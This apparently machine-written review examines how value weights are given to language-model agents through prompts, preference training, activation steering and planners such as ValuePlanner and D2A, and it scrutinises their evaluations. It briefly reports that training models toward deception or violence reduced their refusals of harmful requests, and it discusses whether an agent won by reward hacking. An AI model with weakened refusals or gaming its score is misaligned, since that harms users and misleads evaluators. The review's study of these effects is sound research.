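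Removing the weights lowered ValuePilot's agreement with the full rankings to 61.1% and its success on first choices to 31.8%. The benefit of choosing PROMETHEE is less clear. The analytic hierarchy process, another method for combining criteria, scored 72.9%, which is within the margin of error, though two other methods scored lower, at 67.1% and 68.2%. Luo and colleagues set the 0.7 and 0.3 in the adjustment step partly by checking which split best matched human choices. If those choices came from the same 40 people, the reported scores would be somewhat too high.

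In an earlier version of the paper, Luo and colleagues call the ranking step a "purely mathematical white-box process". Anyone can recalculate it and see which value decided the outcome. Its input scores are harder to check because they come from a neural network. On new scenarios, the network's estimate of how much a scenario involved a value was within 0.2 of the annotation in 66.7% of cases.

The rule is transparent, but its choices are reliable only if the annotations are. GPT-4 first produced those annotations, and another model might have scored the same text differently. When Kim and colleagues had several language models rate texts from −10 to 10 on Schwartz's values, the models often disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value, with a sign-flip rate of 48%. Asking the models to rank texts against each other reduced the rate to 29%.

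### Training the model

A designer can also train a model until it favours a value without any instruction. One common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of them marked as preferred. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the original model's probability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The quantity shrinks as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. A small β lets the model move further from the original.

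The formula has no term for a value weight. The value enters through the choice of preferred responses, so a designer who wants "achievement 0.3" has to adjust the data or β and measure the result.

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026), Arora, Schluter and colleagues trained eight open-weight models in this way on 15 traits such as empathy, honesty, creativity and deception. They didn't use Schwartz's values, which they considered hard to express in conversation. A language model labelled the values in four existing sets of response pairs, and the researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one response expressed the target value. If that response had been the rejected one, they made it the preferred one. They trained a separate version of every model for each value.

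Each trained model then wrote 6,360 texts on political issues, including essays and raps, and a language model listed the values in each text. The result depended on how much training a model had already received.

| Model | No intervention | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, before instruction training | 1.4% | 1.2% | 8.8% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 2.8% | 16.2% | 4.3% | 21.5% |
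| OLMo 2 Instruct | 2.7% | 53.8% | 3.9% | 56.4% |

The figures give the average share of texts that expressed the target value. In models that already followed instructions, the kind most people would use for an agent, a prompt had a far larger effect than the extra training. Lowering β strengthened most values, but by very different amounts. With both the prompt and the training, going from β = 0.9 to β = 0.01 raised fairness from 39% to 82% of texts and engagement from 2% to 12%, while deception fell from 9% to 6%. The same β therefore can't represent the same weight on different values.

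Training also had unintended effects. Models trained for creativity often expressed innovation, and models trained for justice often expressed fairness. Across the models, those trained for empathy, honesty or legality refused more harmful requests than the originals, and those trained for deception or violence refused fewer. Training for creativity reduced refusals more than training for deception or violence did. Training for any of the values made the models more empathetic and validating towards users, which could matter to someone who wants honest advice from a household agent. Arora and colleagues combined the prompt with the training in these tests of refusals and tone, so the training may not have caused all of the change. Scores on general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed.

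The study covers only single values in written text, so it doesn't show what happens when a designer trains a whole vector into an agent that has to act. Training can also produce a separate judge of actions, such as the verifier in the Context-Value-Action architecture.

### Activation steering

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a second list, called a direction, to these activations without changing the model's trained parameters.

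*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and colleagues, applies this to character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The method then compares the model's activations in two groups of responses. According to *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), one group comes from system prompts that elicit the trait and the other from prompts that suppress it. Subtracting the second group's average activations from the first group's gives the direction that Chen and colleagues call a persona vector. Unlike a value vector, it contains no list of priorities.

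The program applies the direction **v** at a given layer by replacing the activations **h** with **h** + α**v**. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. A designer can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations already point along **v**.

A value's weight sets how much one unit of gain on that value counts against a unit of gain on another, whereas the strength α sets how far to push the model's activations. The behavioural effect of that push depends on the model, the layer, the length of the direction and the model's existing leanings. With α = 0, the model keeps those leanings, whereas a weight of 0 means indifference to the value. Doubling every weight leaves a weighted sum's ranking unchanged, but doubling every α pushes the model further from its normal behaviour and may make its text incoherent. Someone could calibrate α by testing many strengths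 and recording the resulting trade-offs, but would probably have to repeat the work for each model.

Steering several values at once makes this harder. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a direction for each of the 19 Schwartz values, then added the directions for two selected values at equal strength. Each person's scores helped determine which two values the program selected, but not the strength. Adding more than two directions tended to dilute each one and increased the risk of incoherent text. *VIAS* (2026), a study of steering by several organisational values, also links simple addition of directions to interference and loss of fluency. Other researchers have tried adjusting the strengths while the model writes, or replacing addition with logical operations on the directions. *VIAS* studies an earlier stage, examining how the choice of example responses affects the directions for overlapping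 values.

Part of the interference may come from the values themselves. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 20 values by pairing answers that expressed each value with neutral ones. They compared the similarities between directions with the distances between values on Schwartz's circle. For methods based on differences in activations, the two were related, with a rank correlation of up to 0.51. Steering towards one value with these methods also tended to raise compatible values and lower opposing ones. Methods that optimised a direction for its effect on the output raised the target value about as well, but changed other values less predictably.

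This spillover makes sense if the aim is to imitate people, whose values tend to follow the same pattern. It's a drawback for a designer who wants high achievement and low power, since those values are neighbours on the circle. The pattern was weaker in an instruction-trained model, where the highest correlation was 0.33, so a designer can't rely on the circle to predict every side effect.

A steering direction may not be specific to its target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* scored every response on two rival frameworks and found that the directions for them were interchangeable. Scoring responses only on the intended framework would not reveal this.

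### How the routes compare

Poole and Jahanbakhsh compare prompts, training and steering most directly, because they used the same model, people and dilemmas for all three. For training, they used DPO to make a separate add-on to the model for each Schwartz value.

| Route | Rank correlation with the person's values | Logical quality (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Full profile in words | 0.29 | 3.64 |
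| Selected values in words | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Training | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Steering and selected values | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Training and selected values | 0.52 | 3.41 |

On this measure, training alone did no better than a well-chosen prompt, but combining the two did much better than either. The language model that judged the answers usually rated their reasoning as weaker when alignment was closer. It may have scored them too harshly, since human raters gave the combination 3.88, not far below the 4.10 they gave the answers without personalisation.

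Training had a larger effect in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study than in Arora and colleagues' instruction-following models. One likely reason is that Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained on dilemmas between two values and tested on more of the same kind, while Arora and colleagues trained on general conversations and tested on political writing.

Power, achievement and other self-enhancement values were the hardest to produce under every method. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's cautious, helpful defaults interfere. If the same is true of household agents, equal weights on different values may have unequal effects, and an ambitious persona may be harder to create than a caring one.

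None of these experiments includes a separate decision rule. ValuePilot's comparison with GPT-5 suggests that such a rule can predict people's choices slightly better than a prompt can, but the test involved ranking ready-made actions, which is easier than planning an evening.

Other differences follow from how the routes work and don't need an experiment to show them. Only a separate rule can guarantee that a weight of 0.8 counts exactly twice as much as 0.4, and only if its designer leaves out conversions like ValuePilot's. A prompt can include both numbers but can't enforce the ratio. Training and steering offer no direct way to enter the numbers.

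Changing a persona is easiest with a prompt or a rule, because the designer only has to edit a number and rerun the agent. Adding a new value to a prompt takes one sentence, while adding one to ValuePilot would require annotating new scenarios and retraining the network. Training can be more flexible if the designer makes a reusable add-on for each value, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did. Steering lets a designer change a value's strength at any time, but it requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't normally give.

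A rule is also the easiest to inspect, since every weight, score and intermediate result is visible. With a prompt, a designer can read the instructions, but the model's explanation of its choice may not describe how it made the trade-off. Training spreads the preference across many parameters, so the practical way to find it is to test the model's behaviour.

A separate rule doesn't change the language model's tone or safety training, so it avoids the side effects that Arora and colleagues found. It can still choose badly if the scores are wrong. A designer could combine the routes by having a language model propose plans and estimate their gains, and having ordinary code apply the weights. The arithmetic would be exact, but if the model overestimated how much fun a board game offers, the agent would still choose the wrong plan for the evening.

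## How does an embodied agent turn a value vector into actions?

ValuePlanner, Zhang and colleagues' household agent, uses a language model rather than ordinary code to turn the value vector into goals, such as a clean table or a full cup. A classical planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves those goals.

Zhang and colleagues divide the work this way because language models can weigh pleasure against tidiness but tend to invent facts or break physical rules in long plans. A classical planner produces only sequences of actions that its rules allow, but it can't judge whether a clean table matters more than a rest. There are too many combinations of single actions to search them all, so the language model plans in subgoals, which are states of the world that the agent tries to bring about one after another.

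### Seven dimensions for one agent at home

The weights cover seven dimensions, which Zhang and colleagues derived from Schwartz's ten values.

| Dimension | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Security-Physiological | Hunger, energy and physical comfort | Split from Security |
| Security-Environmental | Orderly, predictable and safe surroundings | Split from Security |
| Hedonism | Immediate comfort and pleasure | Kept |
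| Stimulation | Novelty, challenge, curiosity and exploration | Kept |
| Achievement | Knowledge, competence and demanding projects | Kept |
| Stewardship | Responsibility for the well-being and order of the home | Benevolence merged with Conformity |
| Enrichment | The quality of everyday experience, including small rituals | New, with part of Self-direction |

They split Security to separate eating from tidying. They also merged Benevolence and Conformity because, with nobody else at home, caring for others and following rules both mean looking after the home. They included the thought part of Self-direction in Enrichment and left out the action part because any autonomous agent already acts independently.

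Achievement has a slightly different meaning for the household agent than it does for people. Schwartz defined it as success by society's standards, and *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) narrowed it to success in other people's eyes. In the simulated home, where nobody can judge the agent, it means gaining knowledge and mastering skills, which in people is closer to Self-direction.

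Zhang and colleagues removed Power, Tradition and Universalism because they saw no place for social dominance, cultural belonging or care for all people in the daily life of a single agent at home. This reads the three values narrowly, because in Schwartz and colleagues' refined list of 19 values, Power also includes control of material resources, Tradition includes family and religious customs, and Universalism includes protecting nature. Someone who lives alone can hoard possessions, keep a weekly day of rest or save water. Stewardship covers a little of Universalism, since it includes conserving resources and caring for plants, but no weight can make the agent keep a custom for its own sake or care about owning things.

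Leaving three of the ten values out of the vector probably matters little in a simulation whose actions include no shopping, cooking or prayer. It matters more when simulating a particular person from a questionnaire, because those three scores go unused. Giving Benevolence and Conformity a single weight would matter if the simulation had a second person, because the vector can't describe someone who is kind but ignores rules.

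The new dimensions also overlap. Tidying can count as Security-Environmental because it keeps the surroundings orderly, as Stewardship because it looks after the home, and as Enrichment because it prepares a pleasant space. Suppose a persona has a weight of 0.5 on every dimension. If tidying gains 3 on each of these, it scores 4.5, while a game that gains 7 on Hedonism scores 3.5. The agent tidies, even though the persona gives order and pleasure the same weight. The choice of dimensions therefore affects how much each value counts, in addition to the stated weights.

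### A home described as a list of facts

The agent operates in TongSim, a simulation platform that runs on the Unreal game engine. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes 115 indoor scenes, thousands of objects and an outdoor virtual city. Zhang and colleagues use one home with several rooms and 94 objects: 36 pieces of furniture and storage, 22 appliances and electronic items, 28 daily items such as food, cups and books, and 8 others, such as doors, toys and patches of dirt.

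The agent has 19 symbolic actions, each a named command such as "pick up this cup with the left hand" rather than a set of joint movements. It can walk to an object, sit, lie down and get up. It can pick things up, put them down, open and close them, switch devices on and off, wipe and wash. It can also eat, drink, read, play with a toy and look at something. It has no action for repairing an object, although the definition of Stewardship mentions repairs, and none for contacting another person.

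Symbolic actions also remove much of the physical difficulty, since walking to an object in another room is a single command for ValuePlanner. By contrast, an agent that Sun and colleagues trained to navigate TongSim's rooms and clear up scattered paper balls succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 100% for people. It bumped into obstacles, got stuck in narrow spaces and had trouble moving between rooms.

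ValuePlanner receives the state of the home in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a standard format for planning problems. A PDDL description lists the objects, the facts that are true of them, and the actions. For each action it states what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. A subgoal is a fact, or a small group of facts, that the agent should make true:

`(on_surface remote_1 coffeetable_1)`

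This means the remote control is on the coffee table. The first word names a relation, and the other two name particular objects. The line does not specify how the remote control gets there.

### How the language model chooses subgoals

Planning starts with a prompt that contains the seven weights and their definitions, the agent's internal state (levels such as energy and fullness) and the facts about the home. It also includes the weighted-sum formula and a note that gains depend on what has already happened and shrink with repetition. The same language model, GPT-4.1, then fills three roles, each with different instructions.

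As the Generator, the agent proposes a complete sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal must describe a lasting result rather than a step towards one, so the agent may include a full cup but not the running tap needed to fill it. It must also rely only on listed properties. If a desk isn't listed as something to sit on, the agent can't plan to sit on it, even if doing so would be common sense.

These rules suit some values better than others. Enrichment is about how the agent does something, but a subgoal can only describe a result. The Generator therefore has to express a ritual as a series of results, such as a tidy table and a lit lamp before reading. Stimulation includes exploring, yet the prompt lists every available object and states that the model needn't search for any.

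One instruction requires every plan to serve several value dimensions. This can counteract the weights by pushing a persona with all its weight on Hedonism towards a more balanced evening than its vector implies.

As the Critic, the model goes through the plan in order, estimates the gain on each dimension and checks whether another plan would have a higher weighted total. It looks for valuable opportunities that the plan leaves out, and for losses worth accepting now for a larger gain later. If the plan would leave the agent exhausted, the Critic might suggest a rest at the end. It also verifies that the subgoals follow the rules and that the agent doesn't walk back and forth unnecessarily.

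The Generator must answer every criticism in its next version. Zhang and colleagues ran four rounds of this exchange in the main experiments, reasoning that language models are often better at checking a plan than at producing one. But the Generator and the Critic are the same model, so they may make the same mistake about how much pleasure a toy gives.

The agent's instructions include the formula, and during planning the language model estimates both the gains and their weighted sum in its reasoning. It may write out the numbers or just assert that one plan suits the persona better, and no code checks its arithmetic. A program computes the weighted sum only after the run, when the researchers score the finished trajectory. Two runs with identical weights can produce different plans because the Generator runs at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for the Critic.

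### How the agent carries out the plan

The agent passes the first subgoal on the list and the facts about the home to Fast Downward, a classical planner. Fast Downward never receives the weights. For the subgoal about the remote control, it might return four actions: walk to the remote control, pick it up, walk to the coffee table and put it down.

The persona's values therefore can't affect the choice between two ways of reaching the same subgoal. If the subgoal is only that the milk is on the table, the planner can leave the fridge open, however high the weight on Stewardship. The language model has to specify that the fridge should be closed as well.

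If Fast Downward finds no plan, it reports a failure. Zhang and colleagues call this a "proof" that the agent can't reach the subgoal from the current state, so the planner filters out goals that the language model has imagined. "Proof" is too strong, because they give the planner 15 seconds for each subgoal, and it can run out of time even when a plan exists.

Even a completed search shows only that the subgoal is impossible under the rules someone wrote for this home. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't revise those rules. It could never discover, for example, that a bowl can also serve as a lid. The filter also doesn't remove subgoals that are possible but pointless.

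The model's third role, Adjustment, revises the remaining plan after every subgoal. After a failure, it looks for the cause. The subgoal may have put a plate on a cupboard instead of in it, or used the wrong type of object. After a success, Adjustment compares the new state of the home with the remaining subgoals, and it can add, delete, reorder or merge them. For example, an agent already at the fridge might take out the milk that a later subgoal needs.

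Adjustment also receives the weights. Its instructions make total value gain the main aim but also require it to change as little as possible. The Generator starts a new plan only when the list is empty, so an agent that becomes very tired halfway through a plan depends on Adjustment to add a rest.

Zhang and colleagues consider LLM-DP the closest earlier system. It also pairs a language model with a classical planner, but it works towards goals that someone else sets and revises its plan only after a failure.

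### One persona's evening

Suppose an invented persona has weights of 0.8 on Stewardship, 0.6 on Enrichment, 0.4 on Security-Physiological, 0.3 on Hedonism and 0.1 on each of the other three dimensions. The agent is slightly hungry, the living room is dark and the dining table has a stain on it. The home contains an apple, a rag, a book and some building blocks. The evening might go like this:

| Stage | What happens | Where **w** can affect the result |
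|---|---|---|
| Generator | Proposes eating the apple, reading the book and wiping the table | In the choice and order of subgoals |
| Critic | Objects that reading in the dark adds little, and suggests cleaning before relaxing | In which changes seem worthwhile |
| Generator | Revises the plan: wipe the table, eat, turn on the lamp, read | In how it acts on the criticism |
| Planner | Finds the actions for the first subgoal: fetch the rag, walk to the table, wipe | Nowhere |
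| Adjustment | Sees that the agent is still holding the dirty rag, and adds washing it and putting it on a cabinet | In whether washing the rag is worth the effort |
| Planner | Finds how to wash the rag, but reports that it can't put the rag on the cabinet | Nowhere |
| Adjustment | Changes "on the cabinet" to "in the cabinet" | Barely, since this is a repair |
| Planner | Finds the actions for the remaining subgoals, one at a time | Nowhere, though Adjustment may still revise the list between them |

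The value vector has its most important influence during planning, before the agent moves. When the Critic evaluates activities for the end of the evening, it might estimate that reading gains 5 on Enrichment and 3 on Hedonism, and that playing with the blocks gains 1 and 7. With this persona's weights, reading scores 3.9 and playing 2.7, so reading stays in the plan. If the weights on Enrichment and Hedonism were 0.3 and 0.6 instead, reading would score 3.3 and playing 4.5.

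A different estimate can have the same effect as different weights. If the model estimated reading's gain on Enrichment at only 2, reading would score 2.1 with the original weights, and the agent would play.

### D2A and desires that change

D2A, Wang and colleagues' desire-driven agent, chooses actions based on levels of desire that rise and fall during the day, rather than on fixed weights. In the main experiments, a character called Alice lives in a locked four-room house simulated entirely in text. Her 11 desires cover hunger, thirst, sleepiness, cleanliness, comfort, health, safety, social connection, joy, passion (her motivation to be productive) and spiritual satisfaction. Wang and colleagues based them on psychological theories of needs, not on Schwartz's values, and gave each a scale from 0 to 10.

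Alice's traits set a target for each desire and usually also how fast her satisfaction wears off. If she is extremely sociable, her target for social connection is 9 and she loses about two points an hour. If she is only slightly sociable, her target is 7 and she loses about half a point an hour. Each step lasts 20 minutes, so her chance of losing a point at each step is two in three if she is extremely sociable and one in six if she is slightly sociable. The extremely sociable Alice therefore falls short of her target more often and has more reason to seek company.

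At each step, D2A works as follows:

1. The language model turns the current levels into words, because models often misread numbers. A score of 2 out of 10 for fullness might become "nearly starved".
2. It proposes three activities, imagines how Alice would feel after each one and chooses the best.
3. A simulator, which also runs on a language model, decides what happens as a result.
4. The language model updates the levels and checks that each change is reasonable. If Alice has gone to the bathroom but hasn't showered yet, she isn't any cleaner.

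In one run, Alice's largest shortfall at the start was in cleanliness, which was 8 points below its target according to Wang and colleagues' formulas. Social connection was 7 points short, and hunger and thirst were each 6 points short. She could have breakfast, shower or meditate, and she chose breakfast, which served both hunger and thirst. She then took a shower and later phoned a friend. The largest shortfall doesn't dictate the choice, because the language model compares the overall effects of each activity.

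Wang and colleagues compared D2A with three other agents running on the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B. ReAct reasons before each action, BabyAGI keeps a prioritized task list, and LLMob works out motives and likely activities from the character's profile. Each agent produced 15 activity sequences, which a language model rewrote in a uniform style. GPT-4o then judged which sequence in each pair was more human-like. It preferred D2A to ReAct in 85% of comparisons, to LLMob in 72% and to BabyAGI in 66%. The caption of the published chart implies the opposite results, but the text clearly presents D2A as the winner.

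People also judged 19 of the pairs. In 11 of them, more than 75% of the people chose the same side, and GPT-4o's choice matched theirs in all 11. The sample sequences suggest that the competing methods were weak. In one morning, ReAct had Alice making breakfast for seven of the eight 20-minute steps. D2A's sample morning was more varied but still quiet, with Alice drinking water, snacking, meditating and napping.

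A second measure, dissatisfaction, adds up how far each of Alice's desires falls short of its target. When the desires started at random levels, D2A reduced dissatisfaction more than the other agents did over eight steps. This comparison favoured D2A, because only D2A received descriptions of the desires it had to satisfy. Each agent also ran only three times. When every desire started at 5, D2A no longer had a clear advantage in a 12-step run, and three people who planned Alice's morning did better than any of the agents. The experiment gives good evidence that an agent meets its desires better when it knows what they are, but weaker evidence that D2A meets them in the way people do.

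D2A satisfied its desires more slowly without the verbal descriptions or when it proposed only one activity at a time. Proposing five activities kept its dissatisfaction fairly low. Adding a plan for the next few hours made its results slightly worse, perhaps because the agent kept to the plan after its desires had changed. The comparisons of planning and number of proposals don't include variation between runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

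ValuePlanner plans a whole sequence before it acts. This is less risky when priorities are fixed, because the weight on Stewardship doesn't fall once the table is clean, although the agent may still grow hungry or tired along the way. The fixed weights also mean that ValuePlanner always has a preference, while D2A has none once all of Alice's desires are at their targets. Zhang and colleagues later compared ValuePlanner with a version of D2A that receives the seven weights and chooses between three complete plans, so the comparison doesn't test D2A's original idea of choosing each activity as desires change.

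## Does changing the weights change what a household agent does?

When Zhang and colleagues changed ValuePlanner's value vector in a simulated home and kept the starting conditions the same, the agent spent its time on different things. It is less clear how closely the agent's behaviour follows the vector, and ValuePlanner doesn't seem to follow it any better than simpler agents do.

The tests used ten scenarios, which paired each of five personas with two starting states for the agent (rested and full, or exhausted and hungry). GPT-4.1 chose and revised the subgoals, and a GPT-5 model with a high reasoning budget judged the finished trajectories.

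### Changing one thing at a time

To see the effect of the starting state, Zhang and colleagues kept the "Achiever" persona fixed and varied how tired the agent was. When exhausted, the agent slept before pursuing its achievement goals.

A weighted sum can produce this result. Suppose the persona has weights of 0.8 on Achievement and 0.4 on Security-Physiological, and reading gains 4 on Achievement, for a score of 3.2. If the agent is so tired that sleep gains 9 on Security-Physiological, sleep scores 3.6 and comes first. If the agent is rested and sleep gains only 1, sleep scores 0.4 and reading comes first. But GPT-4.1 might choose sleep for any exhausted persona, whatever its weights, simply because tired people go to bed. Testing an exhausted persona with no weight on Security-Physiological would help distinguish the two explanations. Under the formula, that persona should sleep only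 if the rest improved what it did afterwards.

The researchers gave two personas with different value weights the same neutral starting state. The "Hedonist" chose leisure and the "Steward" chose cleaning. The names probably had no influence, because the prompt has a field for the weights but none for a persona's name. This is good evidence that the weights affect what the agent chooses, but two selected examples are too few to establish how reliably they do.

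Zhang and colleagues also shifted the weight from one dimension to another in steps of 0.1, starting from the same state each time. When the weight moved between Hedonism and Stewardship, the gain on one fell as the gain on the other rose, a pattern they call "a clear trade-off frontier".

An agent that used only the order of the two weights would change its behaviour when they crossed at 0.5, so its results would probably form two clusters. Results spread along the whole frontier would suggest that the sizes of the weights matter too. The researchers report no statistical test of this. Each of the eleven settings would also need several runs, to allow for the planner's randomness. Even two distinct clusters wouldn't prove that an agent ignores the sizes, since an agent that maximises an exact weighted sum can also switch abruptly between plans.

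The second pair was Security-Environmental and Stewardship, which should support each other. Both gains rose together "as their joint weight rises". A sweep from (1, 0) to (0, 1) keeps the joint weight at 1, so this result must come partly from other settings, which the description leaves out.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the same two pairs across thousands of single subgoals. Subgoals that helped Security-Environmental usually helped Stewardship too, while most of those that helped Hedonism or Stewardship helped only one of them. They take this as a sign that the system captures the structure of Schwartz's theory. But the definitions of Security-Environmental and Stewardship overlap, so tidying was almost certain to count towards both. The study also examined only two of the 21 possible pairs among its seven dimensions.

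### Scoring a whole evening

The main measure is the value gain defined earlier, which a program calculates from the judge's scores for each step.

Action diversity counts the different kinds of action in a trajectory. It should expose an agent that finds one rewarding action and repeats it.

To measure rank alignment, a program uses Kendall's τ to compare the priority order the judge infers with the persona's real one. Each pair of values scores +1 if both rankings put the same value first and −1 if they disagree, and τ is the average score. It ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match, and random guesses average 0.

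Ordinary τ treats a mistake about the two least important values as seriously as a mistake about the top two. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the weighted version from Shieh (1998), in *A weighted Kendall's tau statistic*, which can put more emphasis on either end of the ranking. When neither ranking has ties, the formula is:

τ_w = Σ ωᵢⱼ · sgn(rᵢ − rⱼ) · sgn(sᵢ − sⱼ) / Σ ωᵢⱼ

Both sums run over every pair of values i and j. The persona's weights are r, and s is any set of scores that puts the values in the inferred order. The function sgn gives 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The pair weight ωᵢⱼ sets how much a mistake about the pair matters, and is unrelated to the value vector **w**.

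Suppose an invented persona has weights of 0.6 on pleasure, 0.3 on tidiness and 0.1 on achievement, and the first, second and third places have an importance of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Shieh's method can weight each pair of places by multiplying their importance, which gives 1/2 for first and second, 1/3 for first and third, and 1/6 for second and third.

| Inferred order | Pleasure and tidiness (1/2) | Pleasure and achievement (1/3) | Tidiness and achievement (1/6) | τ_w | Ordinary τ |
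|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure, tidiness, achievement | Agree | Agree | Agree | 1 | 1 |
| Pleasure, achievement, tidiness | Agree | Agree | Disagree | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Tidiness, pleasure, achievement | Disagree | Agree | Agree | 0 | 0.33 |

The last two rows each contain one swap. Ordinary τ scores them the same, but weighted τ penalises the swap at the top much more.

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, can calculate a pair's weight by either multiplying or adding the importance of its two places, and only multiplication gives Shieh's version. With addition, the swap at the top would score 0.18 instead of 0. Zhang and colleagues don't give their pair weights, so we can't work out which mistakes lie behind a particular score. But if there are no ties, a τ_w of 0.80 means that the pairs in the wrong order carry 10% of the total pair weight, which would be about two of the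 21 pairs if all pairs had equal weight.

Ties cause a further problem. Shieh assumed there were none, but a persona can have two equal weights, and the judge has to return a complete order. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) extends the formula to cover ties. If tidiness and achievement had equal weights in the example, the best possible guess would score only 0.91 with Vigna's version and the same pair weights.

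Neither version accounts for the size of each difference, because sgn keeps only its direction. Changing the persona's weights from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.35, 0.33, 0.32) would leave every score in the table the same.

### Better plans, but no closer match to the stated order

Zhang and colleagues compared ValuePlanner with four other agents. ReAct chooses one subgoal at a time. Plan-and-Solve writes one complete plan using ValuePlanner's Generator instructions, without any critique. Reflexion does the same but repairs the plan if a step fails. The simplified D2A described earlier picks one of three complete plans.

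| Agent | Value gain | Rank alignment (τ_w) | Kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.60 ± 3.03 | 0.81 ± 0.14 | 7.27 ± 1.98 |
| Reflexion | 11.48 ± 5.09 | 0.76 ± 0.21 | 10.5 ± 2.74 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 11.80 ± 5.69 | 0.79 ± 0.17 | 10.6 ± 3.92 |
| D2A (simplified) | 11.91 ± 4.88 | 0.75 ± 0.17 | 10.10 ± 2.30 |
| ValuePlanner | 17.08 ± 7.15 | 0.80 ± 0.17 | 16.07 ± 4.82 |

ValuePlanner gained 43% more value than the next best agent, but its rank alignment was no better than the others'. ReAct gained the least value but had the highest rank alignment, by a small margin.

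These results make sense if planning skill and faithfulness are separate. All five agents received the persona's weights and the same definitions of the values. Even an agent that plans poorly can choose a pleasant activity when pleasure has the largest weight, but finding a dozen compatible activities and putting them in a sensible order takes planning skill. ValuePlanner seems to be better at finding and ordering activities, while following the weights may depend mostly on a language model's ability to read the prompt.

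Zhang and colleagues write that ValuePlanner's behaviour is absent from "instruction-following and needs-driven baselines". Their experiment can't support such a general claim, because it compares five ways of planning with values and includes no agent that simply follows orders or responds to needs such as hunger. The instructions for every baseline describe a value-driven agent that should maximise its weighted value gain.

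A high value gain isn't evidence of faithfulness either. Suppose a persona has weights of 0.8 on Hedonism and 0.2 on Stewardship. One agent plays for a while and gains (8, 1), which scores 6.6. Another ignores the weights, does as many activities as it can and gains (9, 9), which scores 9. The second agent scores higher even though it shows no preference between the two values. Since weights can't be negative, an activity that helps one dimension without harming another can raise the total but never lower it.

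Longer plans may also score higher on totals like this. Zhang and colleagues don't report trajectory lengths, but action diversity gives a rough idea of how much each agent did. Dividing the average value gain by the average number of kinds of action gives between 1.05 and 1.18 for all five agents, and ValuePlanner's figure, 1.06, is near the bottom of that range. Its lead may therefore come largely from doing more. ReAct is also instructed to stop when further subgoals would add little, so stopping early may partly explain its low total. Doing more is an advantage if the agent has plenty of time, but a test with a fixed number of steps would show whether ValuePlanner also gains more value per step.

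The researchers anticipated part of this objection. They argue that ValuePlanner didn't get its high score by "reward hacking", such as repeating one valuable action, because it had the highest action diversity and its rank alignment was comparable to that of the other agents. The high diversity is evidence against simple repetition, but it doesn't rule out an agent that accumulates many different small gains. The comparable rank alignment shows that ValuePlanner's priorities were as visible as the other agents' even though it did more. This counts somewhat in its favor, since a long and varied plan could easily have obscured them.

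The wide spreads in the table probably reflect differences in the size of the personas' weights as well as chance. Comparing the agents scenario by scenario would remove the effect of those differences, but the published results are averages.

The number of runs they cover is also unclear. Ten whole numbers can't average 7.27 or 16.07, so at least some scenarios must have been run more than once. Thirty runs, or three per scenario, would fit all five diversity figures. If there were thirty and the spreads are standard deviations, ValuePlanner's lead over D2A is a little over three standard errors in value gain and about one in rank alignment. Repeated runs of one scenario aren't fully independent, so these calculations make both leads look more certain than they are. The lead in value gain is probably still real, at least on this judge's scale, but the differences in rank alignment could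 easily be chance.

Most of ValuePlanner's advantage seems to come from the Critic, which challenges a plan before the agent carries it out. Without the Critic, the value gain was 12.42, close to Plan-and-Solve's 11.80. Two rounds of criticism raised it to 14.61, and four rounds raised it to 17.08. Zhang and colleagues don't report rank alignment for the versions with fewer rounds. But Plan-and-Solve, which has no Critic, had a rank alignment of 0.79, compared with 0.80 for ValuePlanner, so criticism may do little to improve faithfulness.

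Some of the Critic's benefit may come from definitions it shares with the judge. The definition of Enrichment, for instance, mentions tidying a space before relaxing and cleaning up after a meal, so the Critic can request steps that the judge will credit.

Removing Adjustment, which revises the remaining subgoals as the agent acts, raised the value gain from 17.08 to 18.30, though the spreads are wide enough that this increase could be chance. The rate of failed executions rose from 2.97% to 5.13%. Zhang and colleagues argue that Adjustment mainly makes plans more coherent and saves unnecessary walking, which value gain doesn't fully capture. This is plausible, but they report no measurements of coherence or walking distance.

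### What people made of the trajectories

Both of the main measures depend on a language model's opinion, so Zhang and colleagues ran two studies with human participants.

In the first study, 13 people compared pairs of trajectories that different agents had produced for the same scenario. For each pair, they chose the trajectory that better served each of the seven dimensions and the one that was better overall. The study covered 20 comparisons, repeated five times. The researchers describe the correlation between people's choices and the judge's scores as strong.

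This supports the judge's choice of which trajectory achieves more, but not the size of its scores, because people never said how much better one trajectory was. If the judge rated every gain in Stewardship twice as high as people would, it could still pick the same winner on Stewardship each time, but the totals would favour tidy agents. People may also share the judge's tendency to prefer the trajectory in which more happens.

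The second study tested faithfulness. Participants saw 16 ValuePlanner trajectories and inferred how the persona ranked the seven values, without seeing its weights. Each trajectory received three judgments, 48 in all. Zhang and colleagues compared these rankings with 500 random orderings per trajectory and found that participants were clearly more accurate than chance.

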